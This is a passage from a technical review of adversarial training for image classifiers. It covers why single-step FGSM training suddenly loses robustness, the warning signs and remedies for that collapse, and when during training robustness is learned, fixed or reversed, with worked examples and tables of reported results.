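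They proposed instead that a random start helps by making the perturbation shorter. If a pixel value starts 5 levels below its original value and the step adds 10, it ends only 5 levels above the original. With α = 10/255, the typical change is about 7/255 per pixel value. When both used early stopping, FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start did almost as well as the random-start version (45.35% against 45.60%). But length is not the whole explanation. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, point out that N-FGSM, which adds more noise and omits the clipping, avoids collapse with longer perturbations.

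### A loss that bends inside the limit

Collapse occurs when the loss curves so strongly within ε that FGSM's single step jumps over the worst point.

A one-dimensional example shows the effect. Let $t$ be the distance moved in FGSM's direction, in units of 1/255, with a limit of 8. Suppose the loss on one image is $0.3 + 0.04t$ before the collapse and $0.1 + 0.8t - 0.1t^2$ after it:

| Distance t | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
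|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss before collapse | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Loss after collapse | 0.10 | 1.30 | 1.70 | 1.30 | 0.10 |

With two classes, the network gives the wrong label when the loss exceeds 0.69. Before the collapse, FGSM and PGD both end at a perturbation of 8, and neither changes the label. Afterwards, FGSM still ends at 8, where the loss is 0.10, but PGD with steps of 2 stops at 4, where the loss is 1.70 and the label is wrong. Training uses only the losses in the last column, so the collapse appears as an improvement from 0.62 to 0.10.

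Measurements on real networks fit this picture. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) took a collapsed network that had been trained at 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM steps of different sizes. Its accuracy fell sharply at 2/255 but was high again at 6/255. Wong and colleagues (2020) also found that PGD perturbations tend to lie further inside the limit when the network has collapsed than when it is robust.

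Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure the bending with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradient at an image and at a random point nearby:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\left[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\right]$$

The noise η changes each pixel value by a random amount between −ε and ε. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, it is 0.96 for gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3). In the ResNet-18, alignment started at 0.85, which explains why FGSM training works at first. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within the epoch of the collapse.

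Shallow networks can also collapse. The pair saw this at 10/255 in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise, and setting it to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They found no such filter in deep networks. In the 2026 work on weight drift, restoring the most-changed layers of a collapsed ResNet-18 to their earlier weights raised robust accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%, far short of the original 40.9%.

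Continued training does not reverse the collapse, because the attack used in training no longer works. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* measured robust accuracy and training loss along a path from a running average of the weights to the current weights. After the collapse, robust accuracy fell by 69–77% along this path, while the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%. The training loss therefore barely distinguishes a robust network from a collapsed one, although the path does not show how the loss changed over time because it starts from averaged weights.

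### The role of the data

The curvature explains how FGSM fails, but not why the network becomes so curved. In 2022, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked for the cause in the training images. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, then trained a PreActResNet-18 with FGSM. The pattern was different for each class and moved each pixel value up or down by β.

At limits of 4/255 and 6/255, training collapsed on the altered images when β was close to ε, but not on the original images. Much weaker patterns made little difference, and much stronger ones were enough for robust classification on their own. Between these extremes, the pattern is useful but unreliable. For example, an attack of 6/255 can reduce a pattern of 8/255 to 2/255, so a robust network has to use the photograph as well.

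Removing the patterns or swapping them between classes showed what each network relied on. At β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, networks trained with standard training used only the pattern, while those trained with PGD used both the pattern and the photograph. Networks trained with FGSM used both until about epoch 8, when their robustness collapsed, and only the pattern afterwards. Combining the two seems to require a more curved function, which makes FGSM ineffective. After that, nothing in training forces the network to keep using the photograph.

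A control experiment supports this explanation. When the team removed from the photographs everything that overlapped with the patterns, curvature stayed low and none of the tested combinations of β and ε collapsed. The team argues that the same mechanism operates in ordinary images, where curvature also rises before a collapse. That claim is plausible but less certain, because nobody can list the robust and fragile features of an ordinary photograph. Removing fine detail from CIFAR-10 images prevented collapse at 8/255, where robust accuracy rose from 0.0% to 47.0%, but not at 16/255.

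*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats collapse as overfitting to a trigger, as in a backdoor attack, where a planted pattern makes the model predict a chosen label. This would fit the observation that accuracy under FGSM can exceed clean accuracy after a collapse.

### How much warning is there?

Measurements taken once per epoch give little warning. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* examined 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from a public benchmark. Statistics meant to detect growing instability in the curves gave a warning in only three of the runs. The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy did not help either, since healthy runs also had gaps of 15 points.

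More frequent measurements reveal a short warning period. In the same paper, a ResNet-18 trained with plain FGSM at 8/255 collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 with each of three seeds. Robust accuracy fell over about 75 batches. Before that, the cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200–300 batches, or about half to three quarters of an epoch. In two runs, the cosine also fluctuated much more during the last 3,000 batches before the collapse, or nearly eight epochs. That could give a longer warning, but both runs collapsed, so they can't be used to estimate how often false alarms would occur in healthy runs.

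Teymourian and colleagues propose PertAlign, the cosine between the input gradient used to build the attack and the input gradient at the attacked image. It needs almost no extra computation because training already computes nearly everything needed for both gradients. In their plotted CIFAR-10 run, PertAlign and gradient alignment both began to fall at batch 3,775, and accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated around batch 3,825. In this run, PertAlign therefore required less computation than gradient alignment but gave no earlier warning.

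Other signals come later or are less specific:

- *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports that a few training attacks begin to lower the loss instead of raising it before a collapse. In Teymourian's comparison, the share of such attacks reacted later than PertAlign.
- *Subspace Adversarial Training* (2021) found that the average gradient norm jumped as robust accuracy fell, which confirms a collapse but doesn't predict it.
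- *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) found that the size of the perturbations from a multi-step attack dropped together with robust accuracy.
- Curvature rose steeply before the collapse in the 2022 experiments with added patterns, but it also rose in PGD training, where it then levelled off.

The perturbation limit is a better guide to the risk of collapse than to its timing. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255 and the random-start version up to 9/255, with 0% robust accuracy at 10/255. On ImageNet, however, the random-start version failed after three epochs at 6/255 while plain FGSM did not, although the researchers were unable to repeat this with several seeds. The epoch of collapse also varies between set-ups, from about epoch 13 in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting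 in Adversarial Training* (2021) to epoch 64 in *Subspace Adversarial Training*. The measured warning times come from only a few CIFAR-10 runs, so they may not hold at other perturbation limits.

### Detecting a collapse in time to stop

A collapse also affects robustness on the training images, so a small check is enough to detect it. In 2020, Wong and colleagues ran five steps of PGD on a single training batch after each epoch and stopped training if robust accuracy had suddenly dropped. With this check, the version that started from the original image reached 38.86% robust accuracy, and the version with steps of 16/255 reached 40.38%. Clean accuracy was only about 71% in both cases, compared with 85–86% in the full runs, because training had stopped well before the end of its schedule.

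Checking for collapse requires a strong enough attack. In the 2026 weight-drift experiments, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% during the collapse, but ten-step PGD revealed it. On ImageNet images with added patterns, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found collapsed networks that withstood PGD but not AutoAttack.

### Preventing it

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. In 2020 it prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 32/255, but made FGSM training about three times slower. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared it with about twenty other methods on a ResNet-18 at 8/255, using three seeds. All networks used weight averaging except in one PGD baseline. A selection of the CIFAR-10 results shows the cost of each approach:

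| Training method | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 7,027 s |
| LIET | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 2,605 s |
| GradAlign | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 5,612 s |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 1,941 s |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 1,902 s |
| ELLE | 32.46% ± 25.27 | 2,943 s |

LIET, which removes label information from the training attack, came close to PGD training in just over a third of the time. The large spread for ELLE, which encourages a locally linear loss, suggests that some of its runs collapsed. Two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would produce this average and spread. A method can also be stable on one dataset and fail on another. NuAT, which penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, reached 50.10% on CIFAR-10 but 14.41% on CIFAR-100.

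Teymourian and colleagues adjust the step size during training. Their method, SORA, compares the slope of the loss at the attacked image with the slope at the start, both in the direction of the attack. If $v$ is a running average of this ratio, the largest allowed step is:

$$\alpha^* = \min\left(\alpha_{\max},\; \frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\right) \quad \text{for } v < 1$$

and $\alpha_{\max}$ otherwise. In the one-dimensional example, the ratio is 1 before the collapse, which allows the largest step. Afterwards, the slope is 0.8 at the start and −0.8 at the end, so the ratio is −1 and the limit shrinks towards $\alpha_0/2$. The method then draws a random step for each pixel value between zero and this limit. Teymourian and colleagues report that it consistently prevented collapse with the same settings across datasets and networks.

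Another approach repairs the network after its robustness starts to fall. A running average of the weights can stay robust after the current weights have collapsed. In seven of the 11 benchmark runs on CIFAR-10, the average never collapsed, and in the other four it collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the current weights did. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* therefore resets the weights to their average when validation accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 points below its best value. Its training method also penalises differences between clean and attacked logits. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, compared with none of four with it. The runs with the reset had an average robust accuracy of 50.45% under AutoAttack.

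The reset can fail if it happens even one epoch too late. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to 50.61% robust accuracy, while a threshold of 10 triggered the reset one epoch later, after the average had deteriorated, and led to only 7.94%. Four successful runs are too few to rule out a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The method did not rescue plain FGSM training, where the average drifts along with the weights. In one run without the reset, robust accuracy stayed high on the 1,000 validation images but fell to 25.6% on the test set, so a check on those validation images would not have revealed the failure.

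### Sudden collapse and gradual decline

In robust overfitting during multi-step training, robustness falls only on new images, whereas after a sudden collapse PGD attacks also succeed on the training images. Preventing one of these problems does not prevent the other. In 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with FGSM and GradAlign for up to 200 epochs without a collapse, but test robustness still declined slightly when training went beyond 30 epochs.

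The number of attack steps does not completely separate collapse from robust overfitting. Training on two-step PGD also collapsed in their experiments, though only at larger perturbation limits than FGSM. Collapse depends on whether the training attack still finds damaging perturbations. The network may lose some of the same features in both cases. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports that features shared by several classes become less important during robust overfitting and almost disappear after a collapse. That measurement compares networks before and after the collapse, so it does not show whether losing these features causes the collapse or results from it.

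## When during training is robustness determined?

To find out when final robustness becomes hard to alter, researchers change one phase of training, leave the rest as it was, and compare the finished networks. They can't read this from a training curve, which shows only when robustness changes.

Robustness is learned early if an early checkpoint already resists attacks or has features that could be used to build a robust classifier. It is fixed early if changes to later training no longer affect final robustness. It is still reversible if later training can remove it, as happens when robustness suddenly collapses during single-step adversarial training. Robustness learned early is therefore not necessarily fixed.

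### Starting with clean images

Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, left out the attacks at the start of adversarial training. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on unaltered CIFAR-10 images until the training loss levelled off, then switched to ten-step PGD attacks at 8/255 for the rest of the 155 epochs. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold after epochs 100, 105 and 150.

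Robust accuracy stayed near zero until training switched from clean images to adversarial examples, then rose very quickly. The finished network reached 47.9% under 20-step PGD, compared with 46.8% for a network trained on adversarial examples from the start. Training took 7.8 hours instead of 14.7. A run on clean images alone took 2.2 hours, so these times imply a switch around epoch 85, more than halfway through the run.

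The 2020 results for other networks, also under 20-step PGD at 8/255, were:

| Network and dataset | Attacks from the start | Delayed attacks | Attacks from the start, stopped early | Delayed attacks, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 46.8% | 47.9% | 47.8% | 51.9% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 39.7% | 40.0% | 41.7% | 40.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 35.4% | 39.1% | 39.9% | 40.2% |
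| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 14.6% | 14.5% | not given | not given |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 13.6% | 13.5% | not given | not given |

Most of these pairs differ by about a point or less, which is close to the sampling error on 10,000 test images. Early stopping gained 4.5 points for the ResNet-18 that trained on attacks from the start and 1.1 points for the one that started later. The delayed network's advantage at the end of the full run therefore came mostly from declining less late in training.

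The WideResNet's lead of 4.1 points after early stopping is harder to dismiss, but the network it beat may have been a weak baseline. In 2020 Rice and colleagues trained the same architecture against the same attack, and its robust accuracy under ten-step PGD was 56.8% at the best checkpoint and 48.6% at the end of training. Under ten-step PGD, Gupta's early-stopped networks reached 49.2% with attacks from the start and 53.6% with delayed attacks. Gupta and colleagues stopped training based on the loss on clean images, so they probably missed the best checkpoint of the run with attacks from the start. Delayed training did better than the end of Rice's run, but the comparison doesn't show whether it can match the best checkpoint of an ordinary run.

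Gupta and colleagues attribute their result to the weakness of early attacks. They used earlier checkpoints of an adversarially trained network to create adversarial test images, then tested the finished network on them. It classified images made with early checkpoints almost as accurately as unaltered ones, and the attacks became much more damaging around the first learning-rate cut. However, early attacks that fail against the finished network may still have been strong against the network being trained at the time. The switching experiment is better evidence because it changes how the network is trained.

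That experiment shows that the network can become robust without attacks in the first half of training. The first half can still affect final robustness, since the clean images teach the network features that later training builds on.

More recent work supports a shorter clean phase. *Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports comparable or better robustness, higher clean accuracy and 8–25% less computation on several datasets and architectures. If a clean epoch takes about a seventh as long as an attacked one, as in Gupta's WideResNet runs, this saving implies that roughly 10–30% of the epochs were clean.

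Their theoretical argument is weaker than their experiments. It assumes that the final network's average loss under attack is no higher than the average over all rounds of training, including the clean ones. If 20 clean rounds have a loss of 0.3 and 80 attacked rounds have a loss of 1.5, the average is 1.26, which is below the final loss of 1.5, so the assumption fails. Adding clean rounds lowers the average without improving the final network.

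*Ignition Phase* attributes the benefit to features that the network learns from clean images. An experiment on artificial data suggests another reason why early attacks may add little. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024), a network under adversarial training first learned mainly non-robust features. Its robust accuracy stayed at zero until about epoch 150, when the network began to learn robust features. For most of that time, it learned much the same thing as it would have from clean training. The timing is different for photographs, where networks usually gain some robustness early in adversarial training.

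### Switching after the learning rate has fallen

Gupta's networks had lower clean and robust accuracy when the switch to adversarial training came after the first learning-rate cut. The team concluded that training a network to convergence on clean images and then adding attacks was not feasible. They argue that the small learning rate prevents the network from adapting to the attacked images.

A late switch also leaves fewer epochs for adversarial training, which could explain the same result. The early-stopped WideResNet makes this explanation less likely, because it was the most robust network in the table even though its training time of 4.1 hours implies only about 30 epochs on attacked images. About half of those epochs came before the learning rate was first cut from 0.1.

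If the learning rate is the obstacle, a new schedule should remove it. In *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020) took networks trained on clean images and fine-tuned them on PGD attacks with a "slow start, fast decay" learning-rate schedule. They report better clean and robust accuracy than leading methods of the time on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with 8 to 10 times less computation than full adversarial training.

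These results contradict the strongest reading of Gupta's warning. A network that has converged under standard training, and has almost no robustness at 8/255, can still become robust through fine-tuning. The size of the reported advantage is less certain. Jeddi and colleagues show an ordinary PGD run whose test robustness declines late in training, as is usual, so any short method would compare well with the end of that run. This uncertainty does not affect the conclusion about timing, which requires only that fine-tuning works.

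### Weak attacks first and strong attacks later

Other experiments keep the attacks throughout training but change their strength. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first-order stationary condition (FOSC) to measure how close an attack has come to the worst allowed perturbation. FOSC estimates how much further the loss could still rise. The number of PGD steps is a poor guide to this because extra steps can overshoot.

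Let $x^0$ be the original image, $x^k$ the attacked image after $k$ steps, and $g$ the input gradient at $x^k$. To a first approximation, moving from $x^k$ to another image $x$ raises the loss by $(x - x^k) \cdot g$. FOSC is the largest such rise within the perturbation limit:

$$c(x^k) = \max_{\|x - x^0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} (x - x^k)\cdot g = \varepsilon \|g\|_1 - (x^k - x^0)\cdot g$$

The first term is the rise that a full FGSM step from the original image would give with this gradient. The second is the part that the attack has already used.

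For example, suppose an attack can change each pixel of a two-pixel image by at most 8 levels. It has changed the pixels by +8 and −3 levels, and the gradient there is 0.03 and −0.01 per level. The first term is 8 × 0.04 = 0.32 and the second is 0.24 + 0.03 = 0.27, so FOSC is 0.05. The attack could gain that much by moving the second pixel from −3 to −8. FOSC is zero when every pixel with a nonzero gradient has reached its limit in the direction of its gradient, or when the whole gradient is zero.

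"On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training" (2019) describes an experiment in which an eight-layer network was trained on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs, using ten-step PGD at 8/255. FOSC, a measure of how well an attack has converged (lower is better), was much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100. The paper interprets this as a sign that the network was overfitting to strong attacks early on. When FGSM replaced PGD for the first 20 epochs only, the final network was more robust, and the share of late training attacks with a FOSC below 0.1 rose from under 30% to over 35%.

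The low early FOSC values could instead be due to small input gradients. FOSC cannot exceed $2\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, where $g$ is the input gradient, so it is small whenever the gradient is small, even if the attack has done badly. Dividing FOSC by $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$ would separate the quality of the attack from the steepness of the loss. The FGSM experiment compares finished networks, so it doesn't depend on how the early values are interpreted.

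Wang, Ma and colleagues also built a gradual version. At epoch $t$, PGD stops working on an image as soon as its FOSC falls to the threshold

$$c_t = \max\left(c_{\max} - \frac{t}{T'}\,c_{\max},\; 0\right)$$

With their CIFAR-10 settings of $c_{\max} = 0.5$ and $T' = 100$, the threshold is 0.25 at epoch 50 and zero for the last 20 epochs. They compared this with ordinary adversarial training and with a curriculum that increases the number of PGD steps. The 2019 results at 8/255 were:

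| Network and training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | CW attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight layers, ordinary | 66.31% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| Eight layers, more steps over time | 72.40% | 40.12% | 35.77% |
| Eight layers, FOSC schedule | 72.17% | 42.40% | 37.26% |
| WideResNet, ordinary | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| WideResNet, more steps over time | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| WideResNet, FOSC schedule | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

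The FOSC schedule improved robustness by 2–3 points under PGD but by less than one point under the CW attack. The gain shrank when training and testing used perturbation limits close to 2/255. The WideResNet baseline has the same clean and 20-step PGD accuracy as the network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017, so the baseline was probably not retrained.

These experiments show that weak early attacks do no harm and may help a little. They are less direct evidence that strong attacks matter most later in training, because the team did not test the reverse order, with PGD first and a weak attack afterwards. Single-step training provides some of the missing evidence, because robustness vanishes when its attack stops finding damaging perturbations, regardless of how many epochs of successful training came before.

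Training a network with a weaker method first can prepare it for a stronger one. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) uses an improved form of single-step training as a warm-up for PGD training, and reports better robustness in less time than leading methods of that year.

### Slow starts with a large perturbation limit

Strong attacks can also make it hard for a network to start learning. In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020), Liu, Salzmann and colleagues followed a ResNet-18 through its first 2,000 training steps on CIFAR-10, or about five epochs if the batch size was 128. They compared perturbation limits of 0, 2, 4 and 8/255. With larger limits, the gradients with respect to the weights were smaller, the weights moved more slowly from their starting values, and robust training error fell more slowly.

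A model with one weight shows how this can happen. Suppose the only input is $x = 1$, and the loss is $\log(1 + e^{\theta x})$. Without an attack, making θ more negative keeps lowering the loss. If the attacker can change $x$ by up to 0.6, the worst value of $x$ for a negative θ is 0.4, so a more negative θ still helps. If the attacker can change $x$ by up to 1.2, the worst value is −0.2, and every negative θ gives a higher loss than θ = 0. Positive values also raise the loss, so the best choice is θ = 0, which gives the same output for every input.

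The team proved a general form of this for linear classifiers. If ε is large enough, the best linear model ignores its input. The theorem does not cover deep networks, but narrow ones can fail in a similar way when ε is large. If every unit in a layer outputs zero for all training images, no gradient passes back through that layer, and the layers after it receive the same values for every image. Gradient descent cannot repair such a network, so if this happens early in training, the outcome is fixed from then on.

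Most networks escape from the slow start. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues tested how much it costs them by raising ε gradually from zero to its full value. The 2020 results under 100-step PGD, as averages over several runs, were:

| Network and dataset | Full ε throughout | Linear increase in ε |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST, ε = 0.4 | 89.1% | 91.2% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 43.8% | 44.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 45.0% | 46.6% |

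The ResNet-18 gained 1.6 points. The VGG gained almost nothing, although its clean accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4%. In a second version, the team reset the learning rate and ε twice during training and combined the predictions of three saved networks. The ResNet-18 reached 51.1% with a constant ε and 51.5% with the linear increase, so nearly all of the improvement came from the resets and from combining the predictions. A difficult start therefore delays learning considerably but has little effect on final robustness if the network is wide enough to recover.

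The gradual increase helped more when the learning rate was unsuitable. On MNIST, it gave good results over a wider range of learning rates because it sped up training at low rates and prevented divergence at high ones.

### Features that settle early

The experiments on delayed attacks ask whether the network needs attacks early. In 2022 Loo, Hasani and colleagues, in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, asked what it has learned by then. They tracked the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one image changes the network's output on another:

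$$k_t(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f_t(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f_t(x')$$

Here $\nabla_\theta f_t(x)$ is the vector of rates at which the output for image $x$ changes with each weight at epoch $t$. Suppose a network has two weights, and these rates are (2, 1) for image A, (1, 2) for image B and (−1, 2) for image C. The kernel is 4 for A and B and 0 for A and C. Changing the weights by (0.2, 0.1) to raise the output for A by 0.5 also raises the output for B by 0.4 but leaves the output for C unchanged. The kernel thus describes how strongly learning from one image affects the output for another.

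If the rates stop changing, the output depends on the weights along a straight line:

$$f(x) \approx f_t(x) + (\theta - \theta_t)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_t(x)$$

The rest of training then fits a linear classifier to fixed features, which are the entries of $\nabla_\theta f_t(x)$.

Loo and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs, mostly with a perturbation limit of 4/255, and computed the kernel on 500 training images. Under both standard and adversarial training, the kernel changed rapidly at first and was close to its final form by about epoch 30, but the two methods led to different kernels. With a limit of 8/255, the adversarially trained network's kernel took longer to settle.

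#### Robustness from frozen features

To test whether the features themselves carry robustness, the team froze them at a chosen epoch and subtracted the network's own output, so that a new classifier had to start from zero. They trained this classifier for 100 epochs on clean images only. It never saw an attack, so any robustness had to come from the frozen features. The 2022 results on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 4/255, with three runs each, were:

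| Source of the frozen features | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 34.11% | 0.00% |
| 10 epochs of adversarial training | 81.73% | 62.09% ± 1.76 |
| 100 epochs of adversarial training | 79.65% | 55.46% ± 1.79 |
| 100 epochs of standard training | 85.06% | 41.41% ± 9.75 |

An ordinary network had 51.77% robust accuracy after 100 epochs of adversarial training. A classifier that used features from epoch 10 was more robust, which suggests that the network learns useful robust features early.

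The result for standard training is more surprising because the ordinary network had no robust accuracy under the same attack. Training the new classifier on attacked images instead, still with frozen features from standard training, raised its robust accuracy to 76.15%. This result and the success of delayed adversarial training both suggest that training on clean images can produce features that later adversarial training can use.

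However, the reported robustness may be an overestimate. Loo and colleagues measured it with PGD, and they warn that nobody has shown this attack to be reliable against classifiers with frozen features. Attacks built against these classifiers also transferred poorly to ordinary networks. They interpret this as a sign that the classifiers use different features, but an attack that had failed to find damaging perturbations would also transfer poorly. The robust accuracy was 24 points above that of ordinary adversarial training, and it needs to be confirmed with AutoAttack, or at least with a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack.

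Their baseline, ordinary adversarial training, was also low. It reached 35.80% at 8/255, compared with 49.15% for frozen features. A PreActResNet-18 in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reached 46.95% under AutoAttack, which is a stronger attack. Part of the gap probably comes from the late decline in robustness, which also appeared in the 8/255 runs.

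#### Settled features can still change

The features can still change after the kernel's early convergence. In another set of runs, Loo and colleagues trained networks on clean images for 50 epochs and on attacked images for the next 50. The kernel had settled by the switch, but it then began to change again and ended close to the kernel of a network trained on attacked images throughout. This later change was small compared with the rapid change at the start of training.

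The features had stopped changing because the training task had, and they changed again when the task did. This explains how a network can become robust after 85 clean epochs even though its features appear to have converged much earlier.

Vulnerability also appears early in standard training. The team created adversarial images using networks saved at different epochs and tested them on the finished network. These attacks became much more effective over the first 15 epochs and then slowly less effective, which suggests that the finished network relies on fragile features it had learned by about epoch 15. Under adversarial training, the transferred attacks became effective more slowly at first, which agrees with Gupta's finding that attacks from early epochs barely affect a finished adversarially trained network.

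### Removing robustness with clean training

Standard training doesn't reward a network for keeping its robustness, so a robust network could lose it when clean training resumes. In 2022, Loo and colleagues partly tested this by taking ResNet-18s after ten epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and training them further on clean images. They froze the features in some networks and let all the weights change in others. They also compared runs that kept the stored averages of batch normalisation fixed with runs that updated them.

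| Clean training after epoch 10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Change in kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.33% | 48.73% | none |
| Frozen features, fixed averages | 81.73% | 62.09% | 0 |
| Free weights, learning rate 0.0001, fixed averages | 82.11% | 44.99% | 0.014 |
| Free weights, learning rate 0.01, fixed averages | 82.21% | 44.39% | 0.029 |
| Free weights, learning rate 0.0001, updated averages | 52.46% | 20.91% | 0.023 |
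| Free weights, learning rate 0.01, updated averages | 43.22% | 14.28% | 0.062 |

The last column gives the distance between the kernels before and after clean training. Robust accuracy was about 17 points lower when the features could change than when they were frozen. It was only about four points lower than before clean training, provided the averages stayed fixed. Much of the robustness therefore survived clean training.

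In the rows with updated averages, robustness fell much more, and clean accuracy also fell far below its starting value. So those networks were damaged in general and did not simply trade robustness for accuracy.

All these runs subtracted the original network's output, as in the experiments with frozen features, so the final predictions came only from what the network learned during the clean phase. In ordinary fine-tuning, the original output would remain part of the prediction. The results therefore show that robust features can outlast a period of clean training, but not how quickly ordinary clean training would erase a network's robustness. Testing the network with PGD after every epoch of clean training without the subtraction would measure this.

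The late decline in robustness during multi-step adversarial training and the sudden collapse during single-step training are stronger evidence that gains in robustness can be reversed, because in both cases the network loses robustness without going back to training on clean images.

### Freezing and restoring early layers

If later training damages robust features, protecting them might improve final robustness. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, tested this idea for natural corruptions such as noise, blur and changes in contrast. They found that in a network's first layers, the features of clean and corrupted images are similar early in training but become less similar as training continues. In deeper layers, this similarity did not decline steadily.

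Two methods of improving robustness to image corruptions were tested on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs. Early-Phase Stabilization freezes the first layers at an early epoch while the deeper layers keep learning. Asymmetric Weight Reversion trains all layers for a while, then restores the first layers' weights from an earlier epoch and continues training with a much lower learning rate for those layers. Accuracy on ImageNet-C, a version of the test set with corrupted images, rose from 39.2% to 42.5% with freezing and to 43.1% with restoring. Restoring reached 46.5% when combined with an improved training recipe, so that figure overstates the effect of the restored weights.

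The effect varied widely between architectures. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, freezing lowered the mean corruption error (lower is better) from 88.0 to 77.2 in a WideResNet-50 but only from 94.2 to 92.6 in a MobileNetV2. Clean accuracy fell by less than one point in both.

A sensitivity test casts doubt on this explanation. Yang and colleagues froze the first layers of a ResNet-18 at different epochs, from 0 to 40. Robustness to corruptions exceeded the baseline at every setting and declined slightly with later freezing. Restoring the first layers to their weights from epoch 0 also beat the baseline. The weights at epoch 0 are random, so the benefit does not require robust features learned early in training. Preventing the first layers from fitting the clean images too closely may be enough.

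The similarity measurements have a related weakness, because features that barely respond to an image also barely respond to its corruption. High similarity in the first epochs therefore does not prove useful robustness.

These results do not show whether the interventions improve adversarial robustness. Unlike adversarial perturbations, corruptions are not chosen to fool a particular network, so a network could gain four points on ImageNet-C and still have almost no accuracy under PGD. Running PGD on the frozen and restored networks would test this directly.

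### Is there a critical period?

A critical period is a stretch of training in which a temporary problem does lasting harm. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, 2017) reports that networks, like animals, have such periods. A temporary defect in the training images can impair what the network learns, and the first few epochs matter most. The network forms strong connections during those epochs, and these connections do not appear to change with further training.

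Later research has tried to locate these periods more precisely. According to *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025), many training methods bring little or no further benefit after the critical period, but its end has been hard to identify during training. The paper proposes detecting that point with a simple estimate of how well the network generalises, so that training can use fewer examples from then on.

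Attacks in training do not follow this pattern. Gupta's networks trained without attacks for about half the run and ended up as robust as networks that had seen them from the first epoch. This was in effect a deficit experiment with attacks as the missing stimulus, and the networks recovered. If there is a point after which attacks bring little benefit, the evidence points to the learning-rate cut, though Jeddi's fine-tuning results suggest that a new schedule can make attacks useful again. The critical period for general visual features could still matter indirectly, since adversarial training that starts late builds on those features.

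No published study appears to have run an equivalent of Achille's experiment for adversarial robustness. Such a study would switch to clean images for a fixed number of epochs at different points in adversarial training, keeping the number of attacked epochs and the learning rate the same in every run. Gupta's delays all begin at epoch 0, and longer delays always leave fewer attacked epochs. A clean phase in the middle of training would also show whether a network regains robustness faster than it first learned it.

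## Do early measurements predict final robustness?

Early measurements can help researchers discard poor training settings, but there is little direct evidence that they predict how robust a network will be after training. Most large studies attack each network only after training, and those that use short runs rarely compare them with full ones. In published results on adversarial training, small differences between methods have reversed later in the run.

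### Forecasting, ranking and choosing a checkpoint

A researcher may want to forecast a run's final robust accuracy, rank several runs and continue only the most promising, or find a run's most robust checkpoint. A method can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another.

The mean absolute error measures the quality of forecasts. If run $i$ ends with robust accuracy $y_i$ and the forecast was $\hat{y}_i$, then for $n$ runs it is:

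$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\hat{y}_i - y_i|$$
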